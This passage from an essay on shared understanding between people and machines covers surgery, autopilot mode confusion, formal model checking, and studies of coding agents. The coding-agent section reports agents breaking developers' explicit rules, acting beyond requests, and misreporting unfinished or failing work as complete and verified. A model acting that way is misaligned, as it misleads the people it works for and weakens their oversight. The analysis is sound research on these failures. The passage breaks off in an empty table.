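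They are probably right, and the captain in the simulator did ask a question and get a fitting reply. But positive evidence of understanding, such as a reply, can be as uninformative as silence. *Dissecting Common Ground* (Koschmann, Goodwin and colleagues, 2001) analyses a conversation during an operation to remove a gallbladder, which the surgeons could see only through a camera inside the patient. A surgeon in his last year of training was showing a medical student the cystic artery, which supplies the gallbladder with blood. He pointed it out six times before the student gave a tentative sign of recognising it. The student's word was the only evidence that he saw what the surgeon meant, though that was good enough for a first lesson.

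The senior surgeon, watching on another monitor, then questioned whether this was the right vessel. He had performed at least 1,200 of these operations, and the trainee had taken part in 80 or 90. Clipping the wrong structure can cause serious complications, so they agreed to search further. They had been looking at the same operation and might have kept assuming they saw the same artery. They discovered that they disagreed only because the trainee was explaining the picture to somebody else.

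The second premise is therefore too narrow. People also take an easy reply as agreement when their purpose doesn't seem to require stronger evidence, and machines often give easy replies. For example, the flight computer accepts the entry, or a coding agent that has misunderstood what the programmer wanted reports that it has finished the task. Clark and Brennan consider a relevant reply excellent evidence of understanding, but it is weaker evidence when a machine that had misunderstood could give the same reply.

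### Checks that fail together

The experiments on monitoring support the third premise, at least where the automation is consistently reliable. Conversation is also likely to suffer under load. Clark and Brennan note that speakers limit the time they spend on each utterance and often say something inadequate that needs repair. A hurried team may therefore have more to clear up and less time to ask questions.

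Another invented example shows how much fewer checks could matter. Suppose that each check has a 0.15 chance of revealing a mismatch, and that the checks are independent. The chance that ten checks all miss it is

$$(1 - 0.15)^{10} \approx 0.20.$$

Now suppose that a busy operator carries out each planned check only three times in ten. The chance that a planned check succeeds falls to 0.045, and

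$$(1 - 0.045)^{10} \approx 0.63.$$

The operator is then about three times as likely to miss the mismatch.

But the checks that a busy operator skips might not have revealed the mismatch anyway. Checks are not independent, because the same person usually makes them with the same frame, on the same display and after the same training. A pilot who misunderstands a mode label will probably still misunderstand it on the tenth look. Checks by several people can also fail together, as in the simulator, where the captain and the flight engineer both relied on the first officer's answer.

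To illustrate dependence between checks, suppose that half of all operators misunderstand the display so badly that none of their checks can succeed, while each check by the other half has a 0.30 chance of succeeding. The average chance per check is still 0.15.

| Chance that ten planned checks all miss (illustrative) | Operator makes every check | Busy operator makes 30% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 20% | 63% |
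| Half of operators misunderstand the display | 51% | 69% |

In the second row, workload adds 18 percentage points to the miss rate instead of 43. Most misses in that row come from operators who would have missed the mismatch however often they looked. If many real mismatches are like this, workload matters less than the third premise suggests, and the operator's initial understanding matters more.

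Dependence between checks can also help. If six checks each caught a different 15% of mismatches, together they would catch 90%, compared with 62% for six independent checks that each caught 15%. An operator with time for one more check may therefore learn more from a new source than from looking at the same display again.

### When explaining away is reasonable

Explaining an anomaly away is often right, which is the main difficulty for the fourth premise. Sensors fail, and the simulator crew were right to think a leak was unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that gauge faults are ten times as common as leaks and that both produce the same reading. The odds before the captain asked his question would then have been 10 to 1 in favour of a faulty gauge.

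Suppose the captain thought that the first officer would report no trouble in 95% of cases with a faulty gauge but in only 10% of cases with a real leak. The answer would then have raised the odds to

$$10 \times \frac{0.95}{0.10} = 95$$

to 1. But a first officer who understands the question as the real one did, and can keep the aircraft level, might report no trouble in 90% of real leaks too. In that case the odds should have risen only to

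$$10 \times \frac{0.95}{0.90} \approx 10.6$$

to 1. The captain's suspicion of the gauge was reasonable, and he drew the right conclusion from what he thought the answer meant. He went wrong because he took an almost worthless observation for a diagnostic cue.

People also sometimes investigate an anomaly instead of explaining it away. Klein and colleagues describe how Gary, presumably Klein himself, arranged for a colleague to repeat one of his talks in Vienna and asked an assistant to send the colleague the presentation. She sent the slides, but Gary had also meant the handouts for an exercise. The day before the trip, Gary was surprised to find the colleague under pressure, with material still to prepare. He could have put this down to thoroughness, but he went through the slides with the colleague and found that the exercise was missing.

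The objection is right about single anomalies, but it is weaker when a frame depends on several explanations at once. Suppose a frame is right only if five explanations are all right, and each has an independent 80% chance of being right. The frame then has only about a 33% chance of being right, even though the operator had good reason to accept each explanation. An operator who treats each explanation as settled before moving on to the next anomaly will not notice how unlikely the whole account has become.

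Even with these corrections, the argument explains how a mismatch can last but doesn't establish how often this happens. Klein and colleagues describe teams as normally detecting and repairing mismatches, and their evidence for the breakdown comes from incidents rather than counts. People also have little reason to report a misunderstanding they quickly cleared up.

### Can a machine be a party to common ground?

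Clark describes common ground as a form of self-awareness, in which each person is aware of the situation and takes the other to be aware of it in the same way. A flight computer cannot share common ground by this standard. His formal definition is looser and requires only that each party "has information" that the basis for the common ground holds. A flight computer has information about the selected altitude in some sense, and engineers could make it record that the pilot has confirmed the same figure. Whether this counts as common ground depends on whether having information requires a mind.

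Klein and colleagues argue that joint activity depends on a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work together, align goals to some degree and repair common ground when it fails. In 2004 they thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into such an agreement. At best, they imagined future machines taking part as a young child might, literally and with little sense of nuance. In their example, navigation services could find a traveller the fastest or shortest route, but he wants the least confusing one, which depends on what he knows of the area and which landmarks he would recognise.

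Klein and colleagues discuss the view of William Clancey, who would call such machines assistants and reserve "collaboration" for beings with projects of their own. They sympathise, but keep the language of teamwork because it may help designers build machines that cause fewer surprises.

The route example is dated, because a language model can ask the traveller about landmarks and use the answer, though it may not ask. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison by Shaikh and colleagues, in which dialogue from language models was 77.5% less likely than human conversation to include grounding acts, such as clarifying questions. The models often responded as if common ground already existed. Developers have released many newer models since then. The figure also doesn't measure misunderstandings, since a listener who understands at once has no need to ask.

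Comparing these moves with how well the joint task turns out would be more informative. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) does this with puzzles, which pairs solve with or without a shared view. A language model labels each message, for example as a clarification, a repair or an acceptance, and the researchers record whether the finished puzzle matches the target. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) is about a later stage, when an assistant compresses a conversation into memory and uses that memory in another session. The assistant might retain that a user likes short reports but lose the agreement that this report should be long.

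A clarifying question might also reassure users too much, because a user who gets one sensible question may conclude that the system has understood everything else. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), how a system establishes common ground also influences how users judge it, and whether people feel understood can depend on how an interaction is framed as well as on the content of the answer.

The breakdown can happen even if the machine shares no understanding with the operator because, as Clark points out, people act on their own beliefs about what is shared. It was enough for the pilots to believe that the flight computer still had their altitude limits. Whether a machine can share an understanding matters more for repair. When two people misunderstand each other, either of them may notice that something is wrong and ask. With a machine that cannot do this, the operator has to find the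 mismatch alone, using a frame that may itself be wrong.

### Koschmann's criticism

Koschmann and LeBaron (2003) doubt that common ground explains much even between people. In *Reconsidering Common Ground*, they tried to use Clark's theory to analyse a recording of abdominal surgery and ran into difficulties. They concluded that common ground is "a confusing metaphor rather than a useful explanatory mechanism" and advised researchers to describe joint activity without it. According to the summary by Nova, Sangin and Dillenbourg in *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW*, Koschmann and LeBaron object that nobody can observe common ground directly or indirectly, and that the theory treats it as a place where people store things, although no such place exists.

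As the gallbladder operation showed, a student can see the cystic artery clearly and still be unable to tell it from the tissue around it. An earlier version of Clark's theory assumes that the listener can locate the object being discussed, and relies partly on that assumption to explain how people come to mean the same object. Koschmann and colleagues point out that if locating the artery means seeing it as a surgeon does, the assumption is about as hard to explain as mutual understanding itself.

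Nova and colleagues reply that the critics overlook what people use to coordinate. Some of it is in people's heads, such as memories of what a partner did last time, but researchers can observe explicit agreements and visible features of the situation. In their own study, ten teams of three students hunted for a virtual object on a university campus, carrying tablets that showed each other's positions and let them draw on a shared map. Afterwards the researchers replayed the game, asked a player what a teammate had been doing at a given moment, and asked the teammate whether the answer was right. Players most often said they had relied on the plan they made before the start.

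This shows that researchers can study what people believe about each other and check whether those beliefs are right. It does not quite show that researchers can observe common ground, because a player can correctly guess a teammate's move without the two sharing any basis for it, much like Clark and his son with their two notes.

The criticism is most damaging when an investigator gives "the crew lost common ground" as the cause of an accident, since that only restates what happened. It does not rule out the breakdown that Klein and colleagues describe, which can be stated without the term, using only what A believed B knew, what B knew, and whether B asked. For the fuel leak, the video shows what the crew said, and the debriefing gives some imperfect evidence of what they believed. For the flight computer, part of this is easier to establish, because engineers can check whether it kept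 the altitude limits.

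## Language-model assistants and coding agents

A mismatch between a user and a language model should be easier to repair than one between a pilot and a flight computer, because the language model can ask questions, explain its work and revise it. But the model also fills gaps in a request with plausible assumptions. A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run commands, then acts on these assumptions over many steps and describes the result in fluent prose.

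### A request for pagination

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who was working with an agent on a web page of trending memes and asked whether they could paginate it. The agent agreed, and planned to change the code that supplies the memes and make the page scrollable. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent answered that the page already had infinite scroll, so there was no need to navigate by hand.

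The developer had apparently wanted separate pages to click through, but the agent had built one long page that loads more memes as the reader scrolls. The request could be read this way, because programmers also use "pagination" to mean fetching data in batches, which infinite scroll has to do. The developer and the agent could keep using the word while meaning different things by it.

The agent's plan mentioned scrolling, but that was a weak cue because a page with numbered buttons can scroll too. The missing button was a diagnostic cue, which the developer noticed when trying to use the page. The developer's question should then have been a diagnostic cue for the agent, because someone who wanted infinite scroll would be unlikely to ask for the next page. But the agent explained why nobody needed a next page instead of asking whether the developer wanted one.

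If the developer had been busy with something else and had asked for bookmarks and a sorting menu before opening the page, the agent would probably have built both around infinite scroll. Replacing infinite scroll would then have meant changing three features, and the developer would have had to search through more code to find the assumption behind them.

### What developers objected to

The meme page is one of 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues found in 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 software projects. Of these sessions, 14,789 came from chat histories that developers had published using a tool called SpecStory. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a collection of logs from developers who had opted in. Some developers worked in a code editor alongside the agent, and others used a command line, where people tend to delegate larger pieces of work.

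GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and listed candidate episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it rejected 13,778 of the 29,896 candidates because the evidence did not support them. Two experts then examined 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. Annotators also reread 30 sessions for missed episodes and gave the list an average completeness score of 1.77 out of 2. GPT-5.4 also labelled the episodes. Its labels matched the experts' 82% of the time on average, but its labels for causes matched only 72% of the time.

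An episode could have more than one label, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit rule | 38.33% | Expanded a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Built infinite scroll when asked for pagination |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Declared a feature complete just before it failed |
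| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Blamed an outdated configuration for errors in the code |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Changed the shape of some slides when asked why one was landscape |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | Joined two commands in a way the system did not accept |

Misread intent is the category closest to a frame mismatch over goals. In 44.10% of these episodes, or about 12% of all episodes, the developer had left an important gap in the request. Vague requests therefore explain only a modest part of developers' objections. Agents more often broke rules that developers had stated clearly. Some of those episodes may also involve a mismatch, if the agent treated a rule as less important than finishing the job, but chat logs rarely contain enough evidence to tell.

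Only 9.33% of the episodes had a visible resolution. Of those, 91.49% required an explicit correction from the developer, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. Some of the other 90.67% may have been resolved without comment, since Tang and colleagues point out that developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success. The study also counts only misalignment that led to a correction or pushback. It misses mistakes that an agent noticed and repaired before the developer objected, so these percentages can't show how rarely agents correct themselves.

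This method also cannot measure unnoticed divergence. If the meme page's developer had never looked for a second page, the log would have shown a request, a fluent answer and no complaint. The researchers deliberately exclude such cases and those in which a developer silently fixes the code. About 39% of the rejected candidates, or roughly 5,300, were criticisms that the agent had misread the developer's intent, taken an unrequested action or worked in an unsuitable style, although the developer had not visibly objected. Some of these may be divergences that the developer missed. In others, GPT-5.4 may have flagged behaviour that the developer found acceptable.

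Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while broken rules and misreported work made up a growing share of the episodes. The same uncertainty applies to this fall, which could reflect better agents or developers checking less closely.

Developers often object to what agents do. According to Tang and colleagues, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that users interrupted agents in 5% of interactions and pushed back in 41% of turns, and that only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final version. Tang and colleagues used logs from the same collection, so these figures don't independently confirm their findings. The pushback rate is also much higher than the rates Tang and colleagues report, which are 0.13 episodes per user message in editors and 0.05 at the command line. The two studies probably count different things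 as an objection. Baumann and colleagues describe users as very particular about what they want, and a request for a different shade of blue may be pushback without being a breakdown. The survival rate doesn't measure mismatch either, because developers discard code for many reasons and code based on a misunderstanding can survive unnoticed.

### Reports of finished work

When an agent misreports its work, it can keep a developer from looking further. Tang and colleagues describe a case in which a developer asked the agent to re-check every item of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent said that all ten items were in place and that it had verified the feature. The developer then tried to add an internet address and got an error, because the database lacked the necessary column.

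The developer had asked for positive evidence, as research on common ground recommends. The agent gave a detailed and relevant answer even though the feature did not work. Tang and colleagues find that agents in such episodes consistently report partial or unverified results as finished work. In 27.56% of these episodes, the agent had also broken one of the developer's rules, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when it visibly had not.

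Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that research on coding agents neglects their users, point out that automated tests are no longer an independent check on the agent's word when the agent writes them along with the code. An agent that takes pagination to mean infinite scroll could write a test that scrolls down and checks that more memes appear. The test would pass, and the developer would have to read it to find out what it checked.

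Some evidence suggests that language models' answers look better than the support the models give for them. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), people rated 240 answers to decision problems, such as whether an approaching object was a ship. On five-point scales, the answers averaged between 3.4 and 4.2 for qualities such as plausibility and clear advice, but only 2.43 for showing their assumptions, sources or reasoning. The raters agreed very little with one another, so these averages are weak evidence.

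### Assumptions made too early

Logs show what developers objected to, but not how the same model would have done with complete instructions from the start. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took complete instructions for tasks such as writing a function or a database query and split each one into pieces. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

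In one of their problems, a boy called Jay is preparing for a snowball fight. The model is first given only the question of when he will be ready. Later pieces add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that responds before the last piece arrives would answer three hours. The correct answer is five, because eight melt each hour and he gains only 12.

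Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance fell from 90% when models received the whole instruction at once to 65% when they received it in pieces. The models made assumptions early, proposed complete solutions too soon and then relied too heavily on their own earlier answers. Their best-case performance fell only a little. Most of the decline came from unreliability, meaning a wider gap between a model's best and worst attempts at the same task.

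A model's own first answer can therefore act as an anchor, much as a recommendation does for a hurried person. This helps explain why supplying the missing fact later may not correct the model's understanding of the situation. The experiment does not show what a human would overlook, because the simulated user's job was to supply the next piece of information. Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse, because their simulated user always eventually provided everything the model needed. But a real user can tell the model that it has misunderstood. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them, so the size of the drop may be out of date.

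### How often models ask

A model could avoid many early assumptions by asking the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models that had a tool for doing so, each in 100 sessions of underspecified office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the models asked, they had often already done much of the work. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through.

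An agent that asks a question may also fail to ask about the information it needs. In *LHAW*, Pu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge questions from several models. Among trials with questions, the judge rated GPT-5.2 as asking too much in 38% and the Gemini models as asking too little in 31%. Across all models, the share with too little clarification was 26%, rising to 48% in trials where the agent failed the task. Poor questions may have caused some of these failures, but hard tasks could also have caused both the poor questions and the failures. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that performance often levels off or declines as agents ask more questions.

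*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in 20,160 runs. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 48 practical tasks. One version was complete, and the other six left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. The researchers judged the results for every version against the original task, including rules that the agent had not seen. They combined five models with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context.

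| What was unclear or missing | Main effect compared with complete instructions |
|---|---|
| The goal | Agents completed the task less often, by 57.2 percentage points |
| The context, such as which data source to use | Agents used about 66,600 more tokens (units of text) per run |
| The constraints, such as which files are off limits | Agents completed the task almost as often (2.1 points less) but kept to the constraints far less often, by 73.0 points |

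A gap in the goal tends to be easy to notice, because the agent stops, asks or delivers something incomplete. (In the experiment, agents that asked got no reply, which accounts for part of the drop in completion.) When the gap is in the constraints, the agent usually finishes the task, so someone who asked for a report would get it and might not find out that the agent had opened confidential files to write it. An unnoticed divergence would begin this way, though the experiment had no human users and so could not show whether they would notice.

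The 73 points do not measure carelessness, because an agent can't deliberately follow a rule it has never seen. Huang and colleagues also made rules easier to break by giving the agents tools that could reach protected information. The important result for frame mismatch is that a missing rule rarely stopped the work.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers to the agents' questions might have helped by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. In this estimate, much of the unfinished work was completed, but most of the constraint violations remained. Complete instructions had largely prevented these violations, so the estimate suggests that runs which broke a constraint seldom contained a question. This is plausible because an agent with no sign that a rule exists has no reason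 to ask about it, like person B in the common-ground breakdown. The number of questions also varied more between harnesses than between models, so users cannot predict how often an agent will ask from the model alone.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) covers even newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each agent questions a simulated client about incomplete requirements and then builds the software, and the researchers score the two stages separately. Because clarification is required, the test measures how well agents clarify requirements, not whether they would stop to ask on their own.

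### Knowing how the assistant works

Asiana's pilots might have kept their speed if they had understood the autothrottle better. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better explanations also help users of language models. The study involved 48 people who had little experience of AI writing tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use a writing assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the assistant produces and filters its suggestions. Everyone then had 15 minutes to write a cover letter for a job, and could ask for five more. The assistant offered up to five suggestions at a time, and the researchers had made it put a grammar or spelling mistake into two of every five.

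The longer video improved people's understanding, as a short quiz confirmed. The researchers expected this group to catch more mistakes, but their letters contained more errors than the other group's, by a moderate and statistically significant margin. They also accepted more faulty suggestions per word of their letters. Faulty suggestions made up a larger share of all those they accepted, but this difference was not statistically significant. Human raters found no difference in the letters' relevance, flow or tone.

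Rismani and colleagues offer a possible interpretation, that understanding the system made people trust it too much. But in the interviews, people in both groups said they had noticed mistakes in the suggestions. They may have accepted faulty suggestions because they liked the content or preferred to spend their limited time on other parts of the letter.

The result is also fragile. The comparisons of accepted suggestions were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. In an eight-person pilot study, the difference went the other way, with faulty suggestions making up 11% of those accepted by people who knew how the system worked and 22% of those accepted by the others. In the main study, 42% of the group with the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on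 the acceptance of faulty suggestions, but with 48 people they could easily have missed one.

Even if the result holds up, it would not show that understanding a machine is useless. The longer video explained where suggestions come from but not how often they contain mistakes. An Asiana pilot needed to know that the autothrottle does not control speed in hold mode, and a general account of how the engine computer works might not have included that exception. A misspelled word is also an easier problem than a frame mismatch, because the writer and the researchers agree on what counts as a mistake.

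### Whether more rounds of work help

In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that repeated updating with an AI agent may amplify divergence, whereas people usually expect misunderstandings to shrink as they work together. The paper is a conceptual commentary and contains no experiment. It starts from the theory of team situation awareness, which holds that team members correct differences as they go to keep their awareness similar enough to work together.

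Lou and colleagues think that several features of agents could disrupt this process. An agent can revise its plan faster than a person can follow, so the person may be correcting a plan it has already abandoned. Early choices also limit later ones, for example when a bookmark feature depends on infinite scroll. Each intermediate result can look reasonable and anchor the user's judgment, so the work can drift without any step looking wrong. The user reacts to what the agent has already produced, and the agent then treats that feedback as new guidance. The agent's priorities may also change, which can make an earlier correction obsolete.

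The argument can be made more exact with a simple model, which is not theirs. Let $D_0$ be the amount of work that depends on a wrong assumption. Suppose that each round increases it by a fraction $g$, and that the user's corrections then remove a fraction $c$ of the total. After $n$ rounds the amount is

$$D_n = D_0\,[(1+g)(1-c)]^n.$$

If $g$ is 0.2 and the user removes 25% each round, about 35% of the original amount is left after ten rounds. If the user removes only 10%, the amount more than doubles. The break-even point is about 17%. More rounds therefore help or harm depending on whether corrections keep up with new work, and a busy user may fall below the break-even point by checking less. Nobody has measured $g$ or $c$ for real projects, and Lou and colleagues leave open when updating helps and when it amplifies divergence.

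Some findings fit their argument. The models that Laban and colleagues tested relied on their own early mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe a "clarification spiral", in which an agent builds on wrong assumptions, the user rejects the result and explains more, and new misunderstandings follow. Tang and colleagues found that a session had a 51.9% chance of containing misalignment if the previous session in the same project had contained some, and a 33.6% chance if it had not. But misalignment would cluster this way even if no misunderstanding carried over, because some projects are harder than others and some developers complain more readily. The pagination case could also have ended well if the developer had asked for buttons in the next message.

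### Supervising several agents

Developers now sometimes run several agents at once on different tasks. They have to remember what each agent is doing and respond whenever one finishes or gets stuck. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports that 14 developers who regularly work this way found both coordinating and monitoring their agents burdensome. The researchers built a tool to reduce this burden and had 16 developers do matched tasks with and without it. That comparison doesn't show whether a developer running six agents overlooks more than a developer running one.

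If a developer spends five minutes with each agent in turn, each agent works unobserved for five minutes at a time when there are two agents and for 25 minutes when there are six. The longer gap gives a wrong assumption more time to spread through the code, and when the developer returns, they also have to recall what they asked for.

None of the language-model research described here shows how workload affects what people notice. Tang and colleagues' logs do not record how busy developers were. The experiments on multi-turn conversation and clarification used simulated users or none at all, and Rismani and colleagues gave both groups the same time limit. The gauge experiments suggest that people with several tasks would monitor a consistently reliable agent poorly. People might also stop reading closely when they have to approve many harmless commands in a row. But reading an agent's work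 is a different task from watching a gauge, and developers can choose when to read it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study, describes developers who start overseeing the agent while they configure it and plan the work, and who rely on improvised practices and rules of thumb.

Tang and colleagues' command-line sessions may hint at what happens when people delegate more. Developers at the command line objected less often per message than developers in editors, even though each message probably started more work. But when an episode caused damage, it affected the wider project in 31% of command-line cases, such as by publishing the wrong page, compared with 13% in editors. It reached systems outside the project in 8% of command-line cases, compared with 2% in editors. Developers at the command line may have had fewer misunderstandings, or they may have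 caught them later. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so it is impossible to tell from the logs which explanation is right. Tang and colleagues doubt that continuous review by developers can keep up as agents take on longer tasks in the background.

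## Comparing the operator's model with the machine's before use

Designers can look for some mismatches before anyone uses the machine. They describe how the machine behaves and how an operator expects it to behave, and a program searches for a sequence of events after which the two descriptions no longer match. This works for machines whose behaviour engineers can list, such as autopilots. Most published examples concern mode confusion in aircraft.

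### States, transitions and error states

Both descriptions take the form of a state machine, which is a set of states, a set of events and a rule for which state follows each event. A desk lamp with one button has two states and one event. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) reports that cognitive studies suggest an operator's idea of how a system works can take this form too, and that it tends to be fairly simple. This "mental model" is the part of the operator's frame that concerns how the machine responds.

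Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, who developed one version of the method, run the two state machines side by side on the same events. A composite state is a pair $(m, u)$, in which $m$ is the machine's actual state and $u$ is its state according to the operator's model. In simplified notation, an event $e$ takes the pair to

$$(m', u') = (\delta(m, e),\ \lambda(u, e)),$$

where $\delta$ is the machine's transition rule and $\lambda$ is the operator's. Let $b(m)$ be what the machine will do in state $m$, described only as far as it matters for the task, and let $\hat{b}(u)$ be what the operator expects in state $u$. The pair is an error state if $b(m) \neq \hat{b}(u)$.

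A hypothetical autopilot has three modes. In Climb, the aircraft climbs at the rate set on a dial. In Capture, it levels off as it nears a target altitude, and in Hold, it stays level. Turning the dial during Climb changes only the rate, but turning it during Capture returns the autopilot to Climb and cancels the target. An accurate model of the autopilot therefore needs two Climb states, one with a target and one without. The pilot's model merges Climb and Capture into "climbing to the target" and includes no way for a target to be cancelled.

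| State | What it will do | Pilot turns the dial | Aircraft nears the target | Aircraft reaches the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine: Climb, target set | Level off at the target | New rate, same state | Capture | Cannot happen before Capture |
| Machine: Capture | Level off at the target | Climb, target cancelled | No change | Hold |
| Machine: Hold | Stay level | No change | No change | No change |
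| Machine: Climb, target cancelled | Climb without limit | New rate, same state | No change | No change |
| Pilot's model: climbing to the target | Level off at the target | New rate, same state | No change | Holding |
| Pilot's model: holding | Stay level | No change | No change | No change |

Four machine states and two operator states make eight composite states. Five of them are reachable from a climb with the target set, and two of those five are error states. Suppose the target is 5,000 feet and Capture begins at 4,700 feet.

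| Event | Machine | Pilot's model | Error state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the climb | Climb, target set | Climbing to the target | No |
| Pilot turns the dial at 3,000 ft | Climb, target set | Climbing to the target | No |
| Aircraft passes 4,700 ft | Capture | Climbing to the target | No |
| Pilot turns the dial to 3,000 ft a minute | Climb, target cancelled | Climbing to the target | Yes |
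| Aircraft passes 5,000 ft | Climb, target cancelled | Holding | Yes |

Climbing at 50 feet per second, the aircraft reaches the target altitude six seconds after the second turn of the dial. Until then it climbs as the pilot expects. If the pilot takes another ten seconds to notice and stop the climb, the aircraft overshoots by 500 feet.

The pilot took the same action twice, and it was harmless only the first time. An operator's model can safely merge two of the machine's states only if every event has the same effect on the task in both. If the dial changed only the rate in Capture too, the pilot could fly this autopilot safely for years without knowing that Capture existed.

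### The MD-88 case

The example simplifies an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Rushby and colleagues describe the incident, one of five altitude deviations the researchers observed. A crew had broken off an approach, levelled at 2,100 feet and received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot to capture it, and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he switched to a mode that holds airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot began its capture, which also disarmed the altitude limit. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute, which took the autopilot out of the capture.

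The aircraft went through 5,000 feet, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." He levelled off at about 5,500 feet. His explanation was wrong, because the limit had been armed and the autopilot had later disarmed it. He corrected the altitude but still misunderstood why the aircraft had overshot. A captain who drew the same conclusion might check the arming more carefully next time and still overshoot.

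Rushby and colleagues gave the pilot a model with three states, in which the aircraft is holding altitude, has a capture active or has neither. A capture in this model ends only when the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot takes a deliberate action. The real machine has an extra state near the target. When the researchers grouped the machine's states to match the pilot's, the machine still had one transition that the pilot's model lacked, from "capture active" to "capture not active" when a climb mode is selected.

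The researchers could see this difference in a diagram. In a companion analysis, *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) found it automatically with a program called Murφ. Murφ tries every possible order of events and stops when the two models disagree. This is a form of model checking, which engineers use to test chips and communication protocols. Murφ found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds on a computer of the time. Rushby cautions that he did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot.

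The search was more useful for checking repairs. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer, who had examined the same case by hand, suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft was level. Rushby tried this and then had to make further changes.

| Version of the autopilot | Sequence that led to an error state | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Arm the capture, near the target, select vertical speed | The pilot expects a limit that no longer exists |
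| Capture stays armed until the aircraft is level | Arm the capture, select altitude hold | The pilot expects the capture to stay armed, but hold has disarmed it |
| Altitude hold suspends the capture without disarming it | Arm the capture, near the target, press the capture button again | The pilot expects to have cancelled the capture, but the aircraft is still flying it |
| Capture button does nothing while the aircraft is levelling off | None found | None |

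Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals, but their manual analysis did not report the problem with altitude hold. The last repair is less convincing than its clean result suggests, because Rushby wrote the exception for the capture button into the pilot's model as well as the machine's. A pilot who does not know about the exception will still press the button and expect the capture to end.

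Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's memory of whether the capture is armed. As expected, Murφ found many errors. None followed a pilot action once Rushby added a light showing whether the capture was armed and had the pilot check it before acting. This is a rough way to include workload, since a busy pilot is likely to skip the light. In the NASA simulator, the captain could not have used such a light before turning the wheel, because the mode had changed only a tenth of a second earlier. Changing the logic would have protected him from that slip, while a light could only have helped him notice it during the rest of the climb.

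The comparison can also show that operators cannot predict a machine's behavior even when its designers can predict it perfectly. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, describe a switch at the base of the control column. Pulling the column back stops the trim motor if the autopilot is wrongly trimming the nose down, but not if a system called MCAS is doing so, because MCAS disables the switch. A pilot who does not know which system is moving the trim cannot know whether pulling back will stop it. The crew of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in 2018, did not know that MCAS existed. The researchers did this analysis after the accidents, so it shows that a formal model can represent the conflict, but not that designers would have thought to include it.

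### Searching for conflict patterns

In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) object that Rushby's approach requires assumptions about what the crew wrongly believes. They instead assume that pilots understand the autopilot's logic but may miss a change of state.

A Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places, can be used to compare the pilot's model with the autopilot's. One token marks the autopilot's state and another marks the state the pilot would infer from their own actions and the feedback they notice. A transition can occur only if all the places leading into it hold enough tokens. When the pilot changes a mode, both tokens move. When the autopilot changes mode and the pilot gets no feedback or misses it, only the autopilot's token moves. A later transition that needs both tokens in their old places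 is then "dead", because it can no longer occur. A program can search for dead transitions without a list of every false belief a pilot might hold.

Pizziol and colleagues match these dead transitions to three patterns: the autopilot changes state by itself, it undoes something the pilot did, or the pilot's change to one setting also alters another. The made-up autopilot above fits the first pattern because it enters Capture without any action by the pilot.

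To test the method, the researchers designed an autopilot, found three conflicts in it and put ten light-aircraft pilots through all three in a moving simulator. The pilots had 55 to 12,000 hours of flight experience and knew the autopilot would do unusual things. Before the test, they had to explain its logic correctly at least twice, and then they practised recovering from each kind of situation.

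| Situation | Pilots who faced it | Noticed the conflict | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
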